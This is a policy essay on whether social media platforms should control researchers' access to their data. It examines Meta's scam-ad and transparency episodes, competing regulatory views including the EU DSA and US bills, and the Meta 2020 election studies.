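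Running an access programme also costs money. Staff have to vet applicants, remove personal details and maintain a secure environment for the data. Meta put $20 million into a set of academic studies of its users around the 2020 US election, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Its 2025 revenue averaged more than that every hour. Smaller companies would feel the cost more. Zuckerberg suggested in his email that Twitter and Snap might not have the resources even to study themselves.

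### Reasons to open up

Platforms can earn trust by being open. In 2018, Meta launched its Ad Library, a searchable public archive of the ads on its platforms, and expected it to create goodwill, especially over political ads. When Facebook published its first report on popular posts in 2021, Guy Rosen, its vice-president of integrity, called it part of a journey towards being "by far the most transparent platform on the internet", as quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook "transparency report" turns out to be anything but* (2021).

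Auditors also find faults for free. ProPublica's volunteers discovered scam ads carrying malware, which Facebook presumably did not want either. Lancieri and colleagues accept that companies' and outsiders' interests sometimes align this way, when outsiders do research that a company lacks the resources or ability to do. But a large platform can look for faults itself and keep the results private. Even free help may be unwelcome. In 2024, Meta's policy staff complained that regulators kept using the Ad Library to show them scam ads.

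Regulators' goodwill matters most to a platform when a new law is coming. In 2025 Meta staff helped financial regulators in Hong Kong draft a voluntary charter against scams, and a Meta lobbyist wrote that the regulators had "shown huge appreciation" for the company's part. The lobbyist also told colleagues that the final wording committed Meta to nothing new. The regulators said they had no power to make platforms verify advertisers. If a platform can win goodwill without committing to anything new, it has little reason to offer regulators data.

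### Putting the incentives together

Invented numbers show how these incentives combine. Suppose that letting auditors in would earn a platform 10 units of trust, but that they have a 30% chance of finding something that would cost it 100 units in lawsuits and lost advertising. The expected value of opening up is then:

10 − (0.3 × 100) = −20

Blocking costs the platform 5 units in criticism. It loses either way, but it loses 15 fewer units by blocking, so it blocks.

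A legal duty to give access changes this choice only if the expected penalty for refusing, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is more than 15. If the fine is 100 units but the regulator punishes only one refusal in ten, the expected penalty is 10 and the platform goes on blocking. If the regulator punishes one in five, the expected penalty is 20 and the platform opens up. Making findings less damaging to the platform could have the same effect. If the damage were 50 units instead of 100, opening up would be worth −5, the same as blocking.

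Meta's staff did a similar calculation about scam ads. In a November 2024 document seen by Reuters, they wrote that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk, and that this almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". Another document put the likely fines at up to $1 billion. According to the first document, the company's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone said this was not Meta's policy and that the documents gave "a selective view".

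Then, in 2024, Taiwan told large platforms to verify the identity of all advertisers, and Meta's staff understood that each unverified scam ad would bring a fine of $180,000. They calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's entire profit in Taiwan, and Meta hurried to comply before the deadline. Taiwan fined Meta only about $590,000 in all of 2025, so the threat mattered more than the fines themselves. These decisions were about fraud, and Meta could calculate the money at stake to the nearest million. It is much harder to estimate how much an audit would hurt a platform before anyone has done it, and an executive who fears the worst may need a larger threat to allow one.

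In *Moving Targets, Moving Politics* (2026), the political communication scholars de Vreese and Tromble argue that platforms' resistance to the new European rules is predictable, and a sign that regulation is starting to matter. The invented example supports the first claim, since a platform facing a real penalty has more reason to fight the rule. It supports the second less, because a platform would also resist a rule that was expensive and useless.

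The example leaves out several things, most importantly the benefit to the public. Suppose the hidden fault does users 500 units of harm and publishing it would get it fixed. With a 30% chance of finding it, access is worth 150 units to users on average. The platform's calculation omits this benefit, which is far larger than the 15 units on which the platform bases its decision. This is the economic case for a legal duty to allow access. A full account would also subtract any harm that access does to users, such as a leak of their data.

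It also assumes that a fault auditors never find does the platform no harm. Faults can come out later by other routes, as Meta's did, and do more damage because they were hidden. A platform also rarely has to choose between full access and none, since it can open only the parts that make it look good.

### Why silence does not count against platforms

In the example, a platform with less than a 15% chance of a damaging finding would do better to let auditors in, even without a law. Only platforms with a higher chance would block. If users and regulators understood this, they would treat blocking as a bad sign, and platforms would lose more by blocking.

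In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why sellers who can prove the quality of their product would disclose it, even when that quality is below average. The same argument can be applied to five platforms that each know how harmful they are, from 1 (least) to 5 (most), and can publish proof. The public at first assumes that any silent platform is average, a 3. Platforms 1 and 2 are better than that, so they publish. The silent platforms are now 3, 4 and 5, and the public assumes they average 4, so platform 3 publishes too. That leaves 4 and 5, with an average of 4.5, so platform 4 publishes. Platform 5 is now the only silent one, and the public can infer that it is the most harmful. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked for social media, there would be no need for a law requiring platforms to disclose how harmful they are.

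Outsiders can treat a platform's silence as a sign of bad results only under several assumptions, and most of them fail here. Publishing has to do the company little or no harm, but a published fault can become evidence in a lawsuit. The public also has to know that the company has the information. A platform may be silent because it has never studied a harm, which is an innocent reason or at least looks like one, and outsiders can't tell it from a platform that is hiding a result. Platforms have some control over whether they study a harm. Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study the effect of social media on teenagers' health, according to court documents described in Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*.

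The theory also requires the public to be suspicious of silence, and Zuckerberg's email suggests that the public isn't. By his account, the company that reported more abuse looked worse than those that reported less, the opposite of what the theory predicts. He had a grievance and may have exaggerated, but the email shows how the head of the largest social media company saw his incentives.

What a company publishes also has to be provable and comparable. Facebook's executives and its critics could not agree on whether reach or engagement was the right measure of a post's popularity. The public also has to be able to punish the worst platform. A buyer can choose another product, but people who leave a social network leave behind the friends who stay, and advertisers, rather than users, pay the platform.

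Outside audits also differ from the theory because Grossman's and Milgrom's sellers already know what they will reveal, whereas a platform may not know what auditors will find. Even a fairly clean platform may prefer to block them if it is worried enough about a surprise.

Unravelling does sometimes happen on a small scale. After Meta started its Ad Library, Google and others soon launched their own. In 2020 Google announced that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and Meta's staff wrote four years later that this was "recalibrating industry and regulatory expectations". In both cases outsiders could easily see which company had acted and which had not. But it was easier to find scams in Meta's library than in Google's by searching for phrases such as "guaranteed profit", so regulators found more of them there. Meta's managers proposed removing the keyword search, then dropped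 the idea because they feared how regulators would react. Meta's spokesman says the company is not considering removing it.

### Two cases where privacy was not the issue

Platforms that block researchers usually cite privacy, whether or not it is the real reason. Two episodes at Meta are more revealing because nobody's privacy was at stake.

In August 2021 Facebook published a report on the posts, links and pages that Americans had viewed most between April and June. It appeared to be Facebook's answer to Kevin Roose's bot. The most-viewed links included a GIF of kittens and a page from UNICEF. Two days later the New York Times revealed that Facebook had prepared the same report for January to March and shelved it. The most-viewed link in the shelved report was a news article whose headline suggested that a coronavirus vaccine was to blame for a Florida doctor's death. The 19th most popular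 page belonged to The Epoch Times, a newspaper that spreads right-wing conspiracy theories. *Facebook fearing public outcry shelved earlier report on popular posts*, the Times story as it ran in Qatar Tribune, describes internal emails in which executives, including the chief marketing officer, Alex Schultz, debated whether the report would cause a public relations problem.

Facebook released the shelved report the next day. Michigan Public (2021) quotes Stone as saying that the company had held it back "because there were key fixes to the system we wanted to make". He is franker in Redmond's *Facebook's Most Viewed Article in Q1 Cast Doubt on COVID-19 Vaccine*, admitting that Facebook was "guilty of cleaning up our house a bit before we invited company" and that criticism of this was "not unfair". He also defended the article itself, saying that reputable newspapers had reported the doctor's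 death and that the Chicago Tribune updated its story when the coroner announced the cause. He said nobody thought Facebook should have removed such stories.

He was probably right about the article, and the report did not prove that Facebook promoted lies. That makes the decision to withhold it more telling. The report listed popular links and pages, contained nothing about individual users, and used the measure that Facebook's executives had called fairer. They held it back because of how it would look. The episode also shows how much the timing of a voluntary report can matter, since without the leaked emails the public would have seen only the more innocuous report that Facebook chose to publish.

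In 2024 Japanese regulators were angry about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, many of which used fake celebrity endorsements. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser. It estimated that doing so worldwide would cost about $2 billion and might reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. Staff knew that the regulators were searching Meta's Ad Library as a simple test of how well the company dealt with scams. Reuters reported that staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users of the library searched for most, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. One document described the aim as making problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Eventually staff were finding no scam ads for days at a time. A prominent legislator said that fraudulent ads were already decreasing, and Japan did not introduce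 the verification rule.

Meta then adopted the tactic in other markets, including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. Staff wrote that they had compiled a long list of keywords for each country to "mimic what regulators may search for", according to Carrier Management (2025). They also changed the library so that a search showed only active ads by default, which hid those Meta had already blocked. Meta now repeated its fraud checks on any ad that a search brought up.

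Stone denied that this was misleading. He said Meta was deleting the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, and that "when fewer scam ads show up there, that means there are fewer scam ads". He added that user reports of scams had fallen by half in the past year. Deleting the ads does reduce scams, but deleting the ones regulators are likely to find makes the reduction look larger than it is. Suppose 1,000 scam ads are running in a country and 50 of them come up under the words that regulators use. Deleting those 50 removes 5% of the scams, but the regulators see the number fall to zero. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater". Voluntary openness in general carries the same risk, because a company that knows which searches outsiders run can clean up those results first.

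### How to tell self-protection from concern for privacy

Neither episode proves that Meta is insincere when it blocks a browser extension on privacy grounds. A company can be embarrassed about its popular posts and still worry about another Cambridge Analytica. Lancieri and colleagues think companies have abused general privacy claims to avoid scrutiny, but still want private information to stay confidential by default. Certain observations would help distinguish the two motives.

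The most useful test of a platform's privacy argument is whether it sells the same data to companies. X charges anyone half a cent to read a post, so privacy cannot be its reason for ending free access for academics. The evidence on Meta is weaker, because Burnat and Davidson's single rating for commercial access does not establish that Meta's business partners get the data it refuses to researchers. Selling data also does not always prove bad faith, since a company that can be sued for breaking a contract may be a smaller risk than a stranger with a browser extension. But a platform that accepts such contracts from companies should be willing to accept them from universities.

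Another test of a privacy objection is whether the platform offers a safer way to answer the same question. Facebook offered the New York University researchers a controlled environment in which to study the targeting of 2020 election ads. The offer counts in Facebook's favour, though it covered data that Facebook had chosen, about ads that had already run. If a platform rejects every method, including ones that never expose a name, privacy is probably not its concern.

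The timing of a restriction is only limited evidence of a platform's motive. A restriction that follows a data leak looks like caution and one that follows a damaging story looks like revenge, but big platforms have so many of both that a restriction can easily follow one of each.

Better evidence would come from the platforms' records of who applied for access, what they wanted to study and whether they were approved, but outsiders rarely see these records. If a platform approved studies of sport and cooking but turned down equally secure studies of self-harm, privacy could not explain the difference.

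Finally, a platform worried about privacy needs to check that researchers' results do not reveal confidential data before they are published. Lancieri and colleagues point to the US Census Bureau, which lets approved researchers use confidential records, sometimes only in secure rooms. The bureau makes this check but does little vetting of what they study. A platform does not need a say over the conclusions to protect privacy, so one that asks for it is protecting itself.

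## Four views on who should decide about access

Whether a platform's reasons for refusing researchers are selfish or sincere doesn't settle whether the platform should decide who gets access. People who write about that question mostly defend platform control, legal protection, mandatory access, official inspection, or some mixture of the four.

### Platform control

X made the fullest recent case for letting the platform decide. In December 2025 it received a €120 million fine under the DSA, and a third of that was for obstructing researchers. The European Commission (2026) summarised X's defence in its decision before rejecting most of it. The argument for platform control goes roughly like this:

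1. Users trust the platform with their data and will blame it for a leak. X wrote of "users who have placed their trust in X".
2. Some applicants only pose as researchers, and may pass what they get to "businesses or hostile governments".
3. The platform owns the service, pays for the servers and loses users if something goes wrong.
4. So the platform should choose whom to admit, and on what terms.

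Facebook relied on the second premise in 2018, when the Knight First Amendment Institute asked it to exempt public-interest research from its bans on scraping and test accounts. Facebook considered the request for months, then refused because, it said, it could not tell good-faith uses from bad-faith ones. The institute describes the exchange in a 2022 white paper on the Columbia University website. In 2021 Clark promised that Facebook would keep helping "responsible researchers", which left Facebook to decide who they were.

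TikTok has a narrower complaint. In October 2025, the Commission said that TikTok gave researchers too little access. The company replied that it had let in "almost 1,000 research teams" and that easing its safeguards would put the DSA "in direct tension" with the GDPR, according to a statement quoted by TechInformed. The worry is reasonable, since TikTok could be fined for sharing too little data or too much. But TikTok also asked regulators to explain how to reconcile the two laws, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, and a good enough explanation would meet its objection.

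The last step of this argument is weak. Being responsible for leaks justifies a platform in setting security conditions, but it doesn't justify giving the platform a say over what people study. X also claimed some of that power. It interpreted the DSA as covering only research that "directly and exclusively" served the understanding of systemic risks in the EU, and it rejected applicants on that basis.

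In February 2026 X.AI Holdings, one of the companies the Commission had fined, asked an EU court to annul the decision. *X.AI Holdings v Commission* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, lists eight pleas, one of which is that the Commission interpreted researchers' right to data too broadly. Even X no longer argues that a platform may refuse everyone. In Europe the dispute is about how much discretion a platform keeps when the law already requires it to give access.

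### Legal protection without compulsion

Jim Harper, of the American Enterprise Institute think tank, thinks the law should leave researchers alone and leave platforms alone too. Harper (2022), in *Privacy and Other Challenges for Mandated Internet Platform Disclosure*, put the case to a US Senate subcommittee:

1. People give a platform their data under a contract that limits who else may see it. A law that makes the platform pass the data on overrides their choice, however good the safeguards.
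2. A power to force disclosure that looks harmless now could fall to a worse government later.
3. Researchers can find out a good deal by themselves if nobody threatens them with the law.
4. So Congress should remove the threat, and the public should press platforms to cooperate "in ways other than through government coercion".

Harper compares forced disclosure to a fire department that installs cameras in every home to speed up its response. Even if nobody ever misuses the pictures, the residents have lost control over who sees into their homes. This is a better argument than the usual warnings about leaks, because it would hold even if security were perfect. But Harper's own survey research makes it less persuasive. When he asked Americans about eight kinds of privacy concern, control over personal information ranked below financial security, physical safety, reputation and autonomy, a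 result he found "disappointing in a sense".

His proposal also gives researchers little protection. He would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American anti-hacking law, but he is wary of broader immunity because it would leave users with no remedy against a researcher who harmed them. The amendment would have done little to help the New York University team or AlgorithmWatch, because Facebook relied on its terms of service against both.

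People who want stronger legal protection for researchers usually also want the law to require platforms to give them access. Brandon Silverman, who founded CrowdTangle, called legal protection for public-interest scraping "one clear and easy path forward" in Tech Policy Press' *Why Commercial Tools Can Scrape Social Media But Researchers Can't*. He finds it absurd that companies can buy data that researchers cannot get. According to the Berkman Klein Center's 2025 summary of the article, which has the same title, he also wants enforceable transparency rules.

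The American Civil Liberties Union, the Knight Institute and a third group defended scraping in court after X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate. They argued that judges should not enforce an anti-scraping clause when a company uses it to avoid the high standard for defamation claims (Knight First Amendment Institute's *ACLU, Knight Institute and Digital Rights Groups Support Nonprofit in Lawsuit*). The Knight Institute also supports a duty to disclose.

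The law professor Eric Goldman argues against compulsion on different grounds. In *The Constitutionality of Mandating Editorial Transparency* (2022), he predicts that once regulators start checking whether a platform's disclosures are accurate, the platform will change its editorial decisions to please them. So each half of Harper's position has many supporters, but few people hold both.

### Mandatory access

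"We cannot let Big Tech grade its own homework," the Democratic senator Chris Coons said in January 2026, in the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (2026). Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Platforms affect elections, children and public debate, so lawmakers and the public need to know how they work.
2. Much of the evidence exists only in the platforms' own records.
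3. A platform has the most reason to refuse when the findings would be worst.
4. Nobody under scrutiny should choose who does the scrutinising.
5. So the law should make platforms give access, and somebody else should pick the researchers.

The third premise is about incentives, and the evidence from Meta supports it fairly well. Kris Perry, who runs the research charity Children and Screens, makes a point about fairness in the same press release, saying that technology companies "insist there isn't enough evidence" of harm to children while they withhold their data. A company that relies on a lack of proof should not be able to stop people from looking for evidence.

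Coons and the Republican Bill Cassidy had filed their bill, the *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), five weeks before that statement. Under the bill, researchers would send proposals to the National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds much American research. Platforms would have to make approved studies possible, subject to strict privacy protections. They would also have to publish an ad library, moderation statistics, real-time data on viral posts and a description of how their ranking works.

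Europe already has such a law, and its defenders are mainly asking governments to keep it. De Vreese and Tromble worry more that tired politicians and academics will abandon the rules early than that the rules are too ambitious.

A duty of this kind makes a public body the gatekeeper instead of the platform, which is why Harper objects to "government-approved researchers". A science agency can come under political pressure, particularly over a study that might embarrass the government. Lancieri and colleagues would limit this risk by having the approving body judge a study's methods rather than its likely results.

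### Official inspection

Regulators and hired auditors can go where it would be risky to send a graduate student. Their supporters argue as follows:

1. Some of the best evidence consists of trade secrets, security measures and personal records, which nobody should publish.
2. The law can give an inspector the power to demand this material and a duty to keep it confidential.
3. So inspectors should examine it, and the public should get their conclusions.

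Illinois has applied this reasoning to AI developers rather than social media. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law covers companies that develop the largest AI models and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Each must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

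Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the developer must provide everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. But the developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

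Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees a shift here from requiring companies to describe their safety processes to requiring them to show that these are "actually operating as intended". It compares the new audits with those the DSA requires of platforms.

A supporter of mandatory access would reply that the company still picks the auditor. In Illinois, the company also writes the plan the auditor checks it against and sends the redacted report to the state. The rules on fees and conflicts of interest help, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

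Regulators who inspect platforms themselves don't have that problem, and they sometimes disagree with the hired auditors. X told the Commission that its auditor had reached a positive conclusion on its ad repository, the public archive of ads that the DSA requires. The Commission answered that it did not have to take an audit "at face-value". The Commission's own trials had found that X made people wait 200 seconds for a report that it could deliver in 15.

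### Where the views overlap

| | Who picks the auditor | Scraping without the platform's permission | Non-public data | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform control | The platform | Forbidden | Shared if the platform agrees | Depends on the platform's terms |
| Legal protection | Auditors pick themselves | Allowed, with conditions | Stays with the platform | Everyone |
| Mandatory access | A public body | Most supporters would allow it | Approved researchers get it | Everyone, minus personal data and secrets |
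| Official inspection | A regulator, or the company under legal rules | Not needed | Inspectors get it | The inspectors in full, the public in part |

Most actual proposals combine more than one of these views. The Coons bill would require platforms to share data and would also protect people who scrape public pages, provided they use privacy safeguards. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Welcomes the Introduction of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* praises the protection for scraping most.

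The DSA goes further by combining three approaches, namely hired audits, vetted access and public-data access. In X's case, the Commission decided that the public-data provision rules out a contractual ban on scraping by researchers who qualify. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, add that these researchers need not ask the platform first, though they risk being blocked until they show that they qualify.

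The Knight Institute's white paper calls mandatory disclosure "necessary" but also supports a right to scrape, because unless researchers can collect their own data, nobody can check whether what the platform hands over is complete.

Outside audits also help regulators. The Commission's evidence on X's ad repository included a test by the Mozilla Foundation and CheckFirst, alongside the Commission's own trials. Mozilla was uneasy about this and asked for five changes to the minutes of its meeting with the Commission, so that nobody would think it had set out to judge whether X was obeying the law. Researchers who want platforms to talk to them may not want to appear to be working for a regulator.

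No combination of these views resolves the conflicts over whether a platform may forbid outsiders to collect the information it displays and whether the law may require it to hand over information it does not display.

### What would change their minds

Some of the disagreement is factual, about whether platforms cooperate well enough voluntarily. If leaving access to the platforms works, their access programmes should survive embarrassing findings, so the closure of CrowdTangle is a bad sign. If several programmes stayed open through years of bad press, that would be a good sign, and supporters of mandatory access should then reconsider whether a law is worth the trouble.

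People like Harper, who would leave delivery data with the platform, have the most reason to ask what it adds to outside tests. The useful cases are those where someone ran an outside test and later saw the platform's records. If the records often revealed causes or faults that the test had missed, leaving them with the platform would mean losing a lot of information, but if they mostly confirmed the test, a duty to disclose them would add little.

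Whether access harms users or the platform can be judged partly by counting leaks and costs. Years of research without a leak should reassure a supporter of platform control, especially if the platform's paying customers had a worse record. One serious leak from an approved project should trouble a supporter of mandatory access. But counting leaks can't settle the moral question of whether it wrongs people to pass their data to a careful researcher without asking them. Asking users might help, since Harper's objection rests on choices he believes they have made.

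Whether legal protection for researchers could replace a duty to disclose depends on what platforms do when they can no longer sue. Facebook disabled ProPublica's extension by changing its own code, without going to court. If protected researchers kept getting good data, some supporters of mandatory access could settle for protection. If platforms blocked researchers by technical means instead, Harper's allies would have to choose between accepting mandatory access and knowing less about the platforms.

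The free speech concern would gain support if a platform changed its treatment of lawful posts after a regulator demanded data. Even a few clear examples should worry supporters of mandatory access and of official inspection, because both depend on governments behaving well. A long period of enforcement without any examples would count against Goldman's prediction. It would not fully answer Harper, who judges a power by what a bad government could do with it. How much knowledge to give up under a decent government to guard against a bad one is also a moral question.

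The last question is whether a legal duty works once a country has one. Supporters of mandatory access should look at how many researchers get data, how long they wait and whether their findings lead to any changes. Supporters of official inspection should look at whether hired auditors catch faults before outsiders do. Illinois will have no evidence on this until its first audits in 2028, so for now the evidence has to come from Europe.

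## Whether voluntary cooperation gives researchers enough

Facebook has twice agreed to share data with academics on a large scale. In 2018 it promised data to a consortium called Social Science One, and in 2020 it let a team of academics design experiments on Facebook and Instagram users during the US presidential election. Facebook called the consortium a model for working with academics and wanted both projects to look good, so they are a fair test of what platforms will do without a law, though they may overstate it.

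### Social Science One

In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg planned to give academics data on how people interacted with posts and links, to help them study misinformation. The main data set covers every web address that Facebook users have shared publicly at least 100 times since January 2017. According to an addendum to the research note *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, it gives the number of views, clicks, shares, comments and reactions for each address, along with users' country, age, gender and political identity. The view counts were especially useful because outsiders cannot collect them by scraping.

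Researchers had to wait for the data. Heiss and Freiling (2026) write in *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research* that researchers struggled from the start to get what Facebook had promised. When The New York Times published *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* in 2021, more than three years had passed since Zuckerberg's announcement, and researchers had been using the data for about two years.

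Facebook had accidentally left about half of its American users out of the data because it could not detect their political leaning. These users seldom interacted with political pages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 million of 100 million politically active users saw a false story, and 2 million of 100 million other users did. The true share is 6%, but a researcher using the flawed data would have calculated 10%.

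Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino, not Facebook, found the error, according to Feinberg in The Independent. On 10 September 2021 Facebook admitted the mistake on a monthly call with about three dozen researchers and apologised. Data from other countries was unaffected, but nobody knew how many papers had relied on the American figures, according to the Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. Nothing suggests that Facebook did this on purpose, but the error lasted for two years because the researchers had no way to count Facebook's users themselves.

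The data set was still valuable after Facebook admitted the problem. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used it in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* to make the most serious criticism of the 2020 election study. They note that Facebook has not updated the data since 2022.

### Who did what in the 2020 election study

When Facebook (2020) announced the election study that August, it promised that the academics would file their research plans in advance (preregistration) and publish in open-access journals. Participants would have to give informed consent, and other researchers would get de-identified data. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, would observe the project and comment on it publicly.

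Two academics led the outside team, Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University. They picked 15 others. Wagner described how the work was divided in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*:

| | The academics | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Took none | Paid for the study |
| Experiments | Designed them | Could refuse on privacy or legal grounds, and ruled out inventing new features |
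| Records of individual users | Never held them | Held them |
| Analysis | Chose the methods and checked the code | Ran the code and advised |
| Papers | Controlled the text | Could not block the results |

Academics who work with platforms often become temporary employees, which lets them see the raw data. This team refused, so that nobody could say it worked for Meta. It therefore had to ask Meta's researchers to run its analyses, sometimes watching on a shared screen.

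Wagner attended more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews. He concluded that the studies were rigorous, transparent and ethical, and that Meta had mostly kept its promises. His findings are strong evidence that a company can cooperate honestly with researchers whose work may embarrass it.

### What the experiments found

The first four papers came out in July 2023, and three of them reported experiments that changed people's feeds around the 2020 US election. About 14.6 million Facebook users saw an invitation to take part at the top of their feeds, and 193,880 of them, or 1.3%, agreed, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). Volunteers used Facebook more than most people, so the researchers weighted the results to resemble the wider population of users.

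Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied echo chambers in an experiment with 23,377 participants. For three months they lowered the ranking of posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's politics, and compared those users with others whose feeds they left unchanged. A typical user in the comparison group saw 267 posts a day, 143 of them from like-minded sources. A typical treated user saw 255, 92 of them from like-minded sources. The treated users saw less uncivil content, but they were more likely to react to the like-minded posts that remained.

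The team found no measurable effect on participants' attitudes across eight outcomes, including affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. It could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. If people rated a party on a 100-point scale and their answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, that would be 2.4 points.

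*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports another experiment, which replaced the usual feed with one that put the newest posts first. People spent less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw almost half as much uncivil content, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Again the researchers detected no significant change in polarization, political knowledge or turnout. They got much the same result when they removed reshared posts, although those users may have learned less news.

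Some of the papers' findings were unfavorable to Meta. The fourth paper used records on 208 million American adults and found that liberals and conservatives on Facebook saw largely different political news, and that the audience for misinformation was mostly conservative. Facebook's ranking and users' own choices both added to the divide.

The project was still producing results in 2026. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed all political ads from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the election. The experiment had 36,906 participants on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarization, turnout or opinions of the candidates. They could rule out an effect on affective polarization larger than 0.043 standard deviations, which is about how much it has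 grown in the United States every two years since 1978.

These are good estimates of a narrow effect. The experiments lasted weeks or months and took place at the height of a campaign, when most people had made up their minds. They could not undo years of using Facebook, and a user whose feed changed still had friends whose feeds had not. Wagner said the study would ideally have started two Januaries before the election. But the opportunity came only in the spring before the election, and the academics had to rush to design the experiments and get ethical approval.

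Munger makes a broader criticism in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* He grants that the studies are the best of their kind, but doubts that precise numbers from one platform in one autumn apply to other platforms or times, because platforms change too quickly for anyone to repeat the work. He wants regulators to make platforms measure and disclose their own effects. His objection would also apply to much of the research that a law might make possible, so it is more an argument against relying on academic studies to govern platforms than against voluntary cooperation.

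Meta drew a bolder conclusion from the first papers than the academics did. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said the papers added to the evidence that key features of its platforms did not "alone" cause harmful polarization. Science, which published three of the papers, objected to his interpretation. Wagner agreed with the journal, saying that no serious researcher had blamed social media alone. Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out, but held it back after the academics protested.

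### The emergency measures

The experiment compared the newest-first feed with Meta's ordinary feed, which was changing at the time. After the election, as false claims of voter fraud spread, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking, some of which reduced the visibility of untrustworthy news. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes in their paper. Bagchi and colleagues noticed the overlap and tried to measure it with the Social Science One data.

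Researchers compared views of news from trustworthy and untrustworthy outlets in the year around the experiment. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than usual. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, so the two periods overlapped for seven weeks.

Guess and colleagues found that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed. If the newest-first feed had 100 untrustworthy posts, the algorithmic feed had about 59. Suppose the emergency measures had removed 24% of the untrustworthy posts the algorithm would normally have shown. Without those measures, the algorithmic feed would have had about 78, which is 22% fewer than the newest-first feed instead of 41%.

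That rough calculation probably overstates the problem in one respect, because the measures began almost six weeks into the experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently. But election falsehoods may have surged at the same time, in which case the measures' effect was larger than 24%. The size of the error is unclear because the public does not know when most of the 63 changes began or what they did.

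The criticism weakens the claim that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation more than it weakens the finding on attitudes. The experiment may have compared the newest-first feed with an unusually mild version of Facebook's algorithmic feed, so we cannot use it to determine how the harsher version affects people's politics. But this is not evidence that the harsher version polarizes them. The experiment on political ads ended at the election, so measures introduced afterwards can hardly explain why it found no effect.

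Science published the letter from Bagchi and colleagues in September 2024, along with an editorial by Thorp and Vinson (2024), *Context matters in social media*. The editors said Meta's emergency efforts might have influenced the paper's conclusions, according to the Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

The researchers who ran the experiment acknowledged that the changes could have affected their results, Heiss and Freiling report. They had already cautioned in their paper that the outcome might differ "if a different content ranking system were used". That caution was about replacing the usual algorithm with something other than a newest-first feed, whereas Bagchi and colleagues objected that the usual algorithm was not running for part of the experiment.

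The academics had preregistered their plans, but Meta did not have to register changes to its ranking. As Bagchi and colleagues point out, a company that knows researchers are studying it could improve its algorithm until the study ends. They do not claim that Meta did this, and it had another obvious reason to change its ranking after the 2020 election. A rule requiring platforms to log major ranking changes would address the problem whatever the company's motive.

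### What only the company could provide

Guess told Princeton SPIA (2023) that experiments on the platforms themselves are "the holy grail for research on social media and politics". Only Meta could reorder the feeds of tens of thousands of people inside its own apps, remove every political ad from those feeds, and link what each person saw to their survey answers. Wagner thought that in 2020 this work was probably not possible any other way. This is the best argument for cooperation, and a duty to hand over existing records would not replace cooperation, because an experiment requires the company to change its product.

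Outsiders can run some experiments without a platform's help. To study what happens when people deactivate their accounts, researchers only need those people to agree. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports such a study during the 2022 French presidential election. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide for researchers who want to reorder feeds in field experiments.

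X lets users switch between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. In 2023, Ekaterina Zhuravskaya and colleagues ran an experiment with 4,965 active American users, without the company's involvement. According to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, they found that the algorithmic feed shifted users' political views towards conservatism, and that the shift lasted after users went back to the chronological feed.

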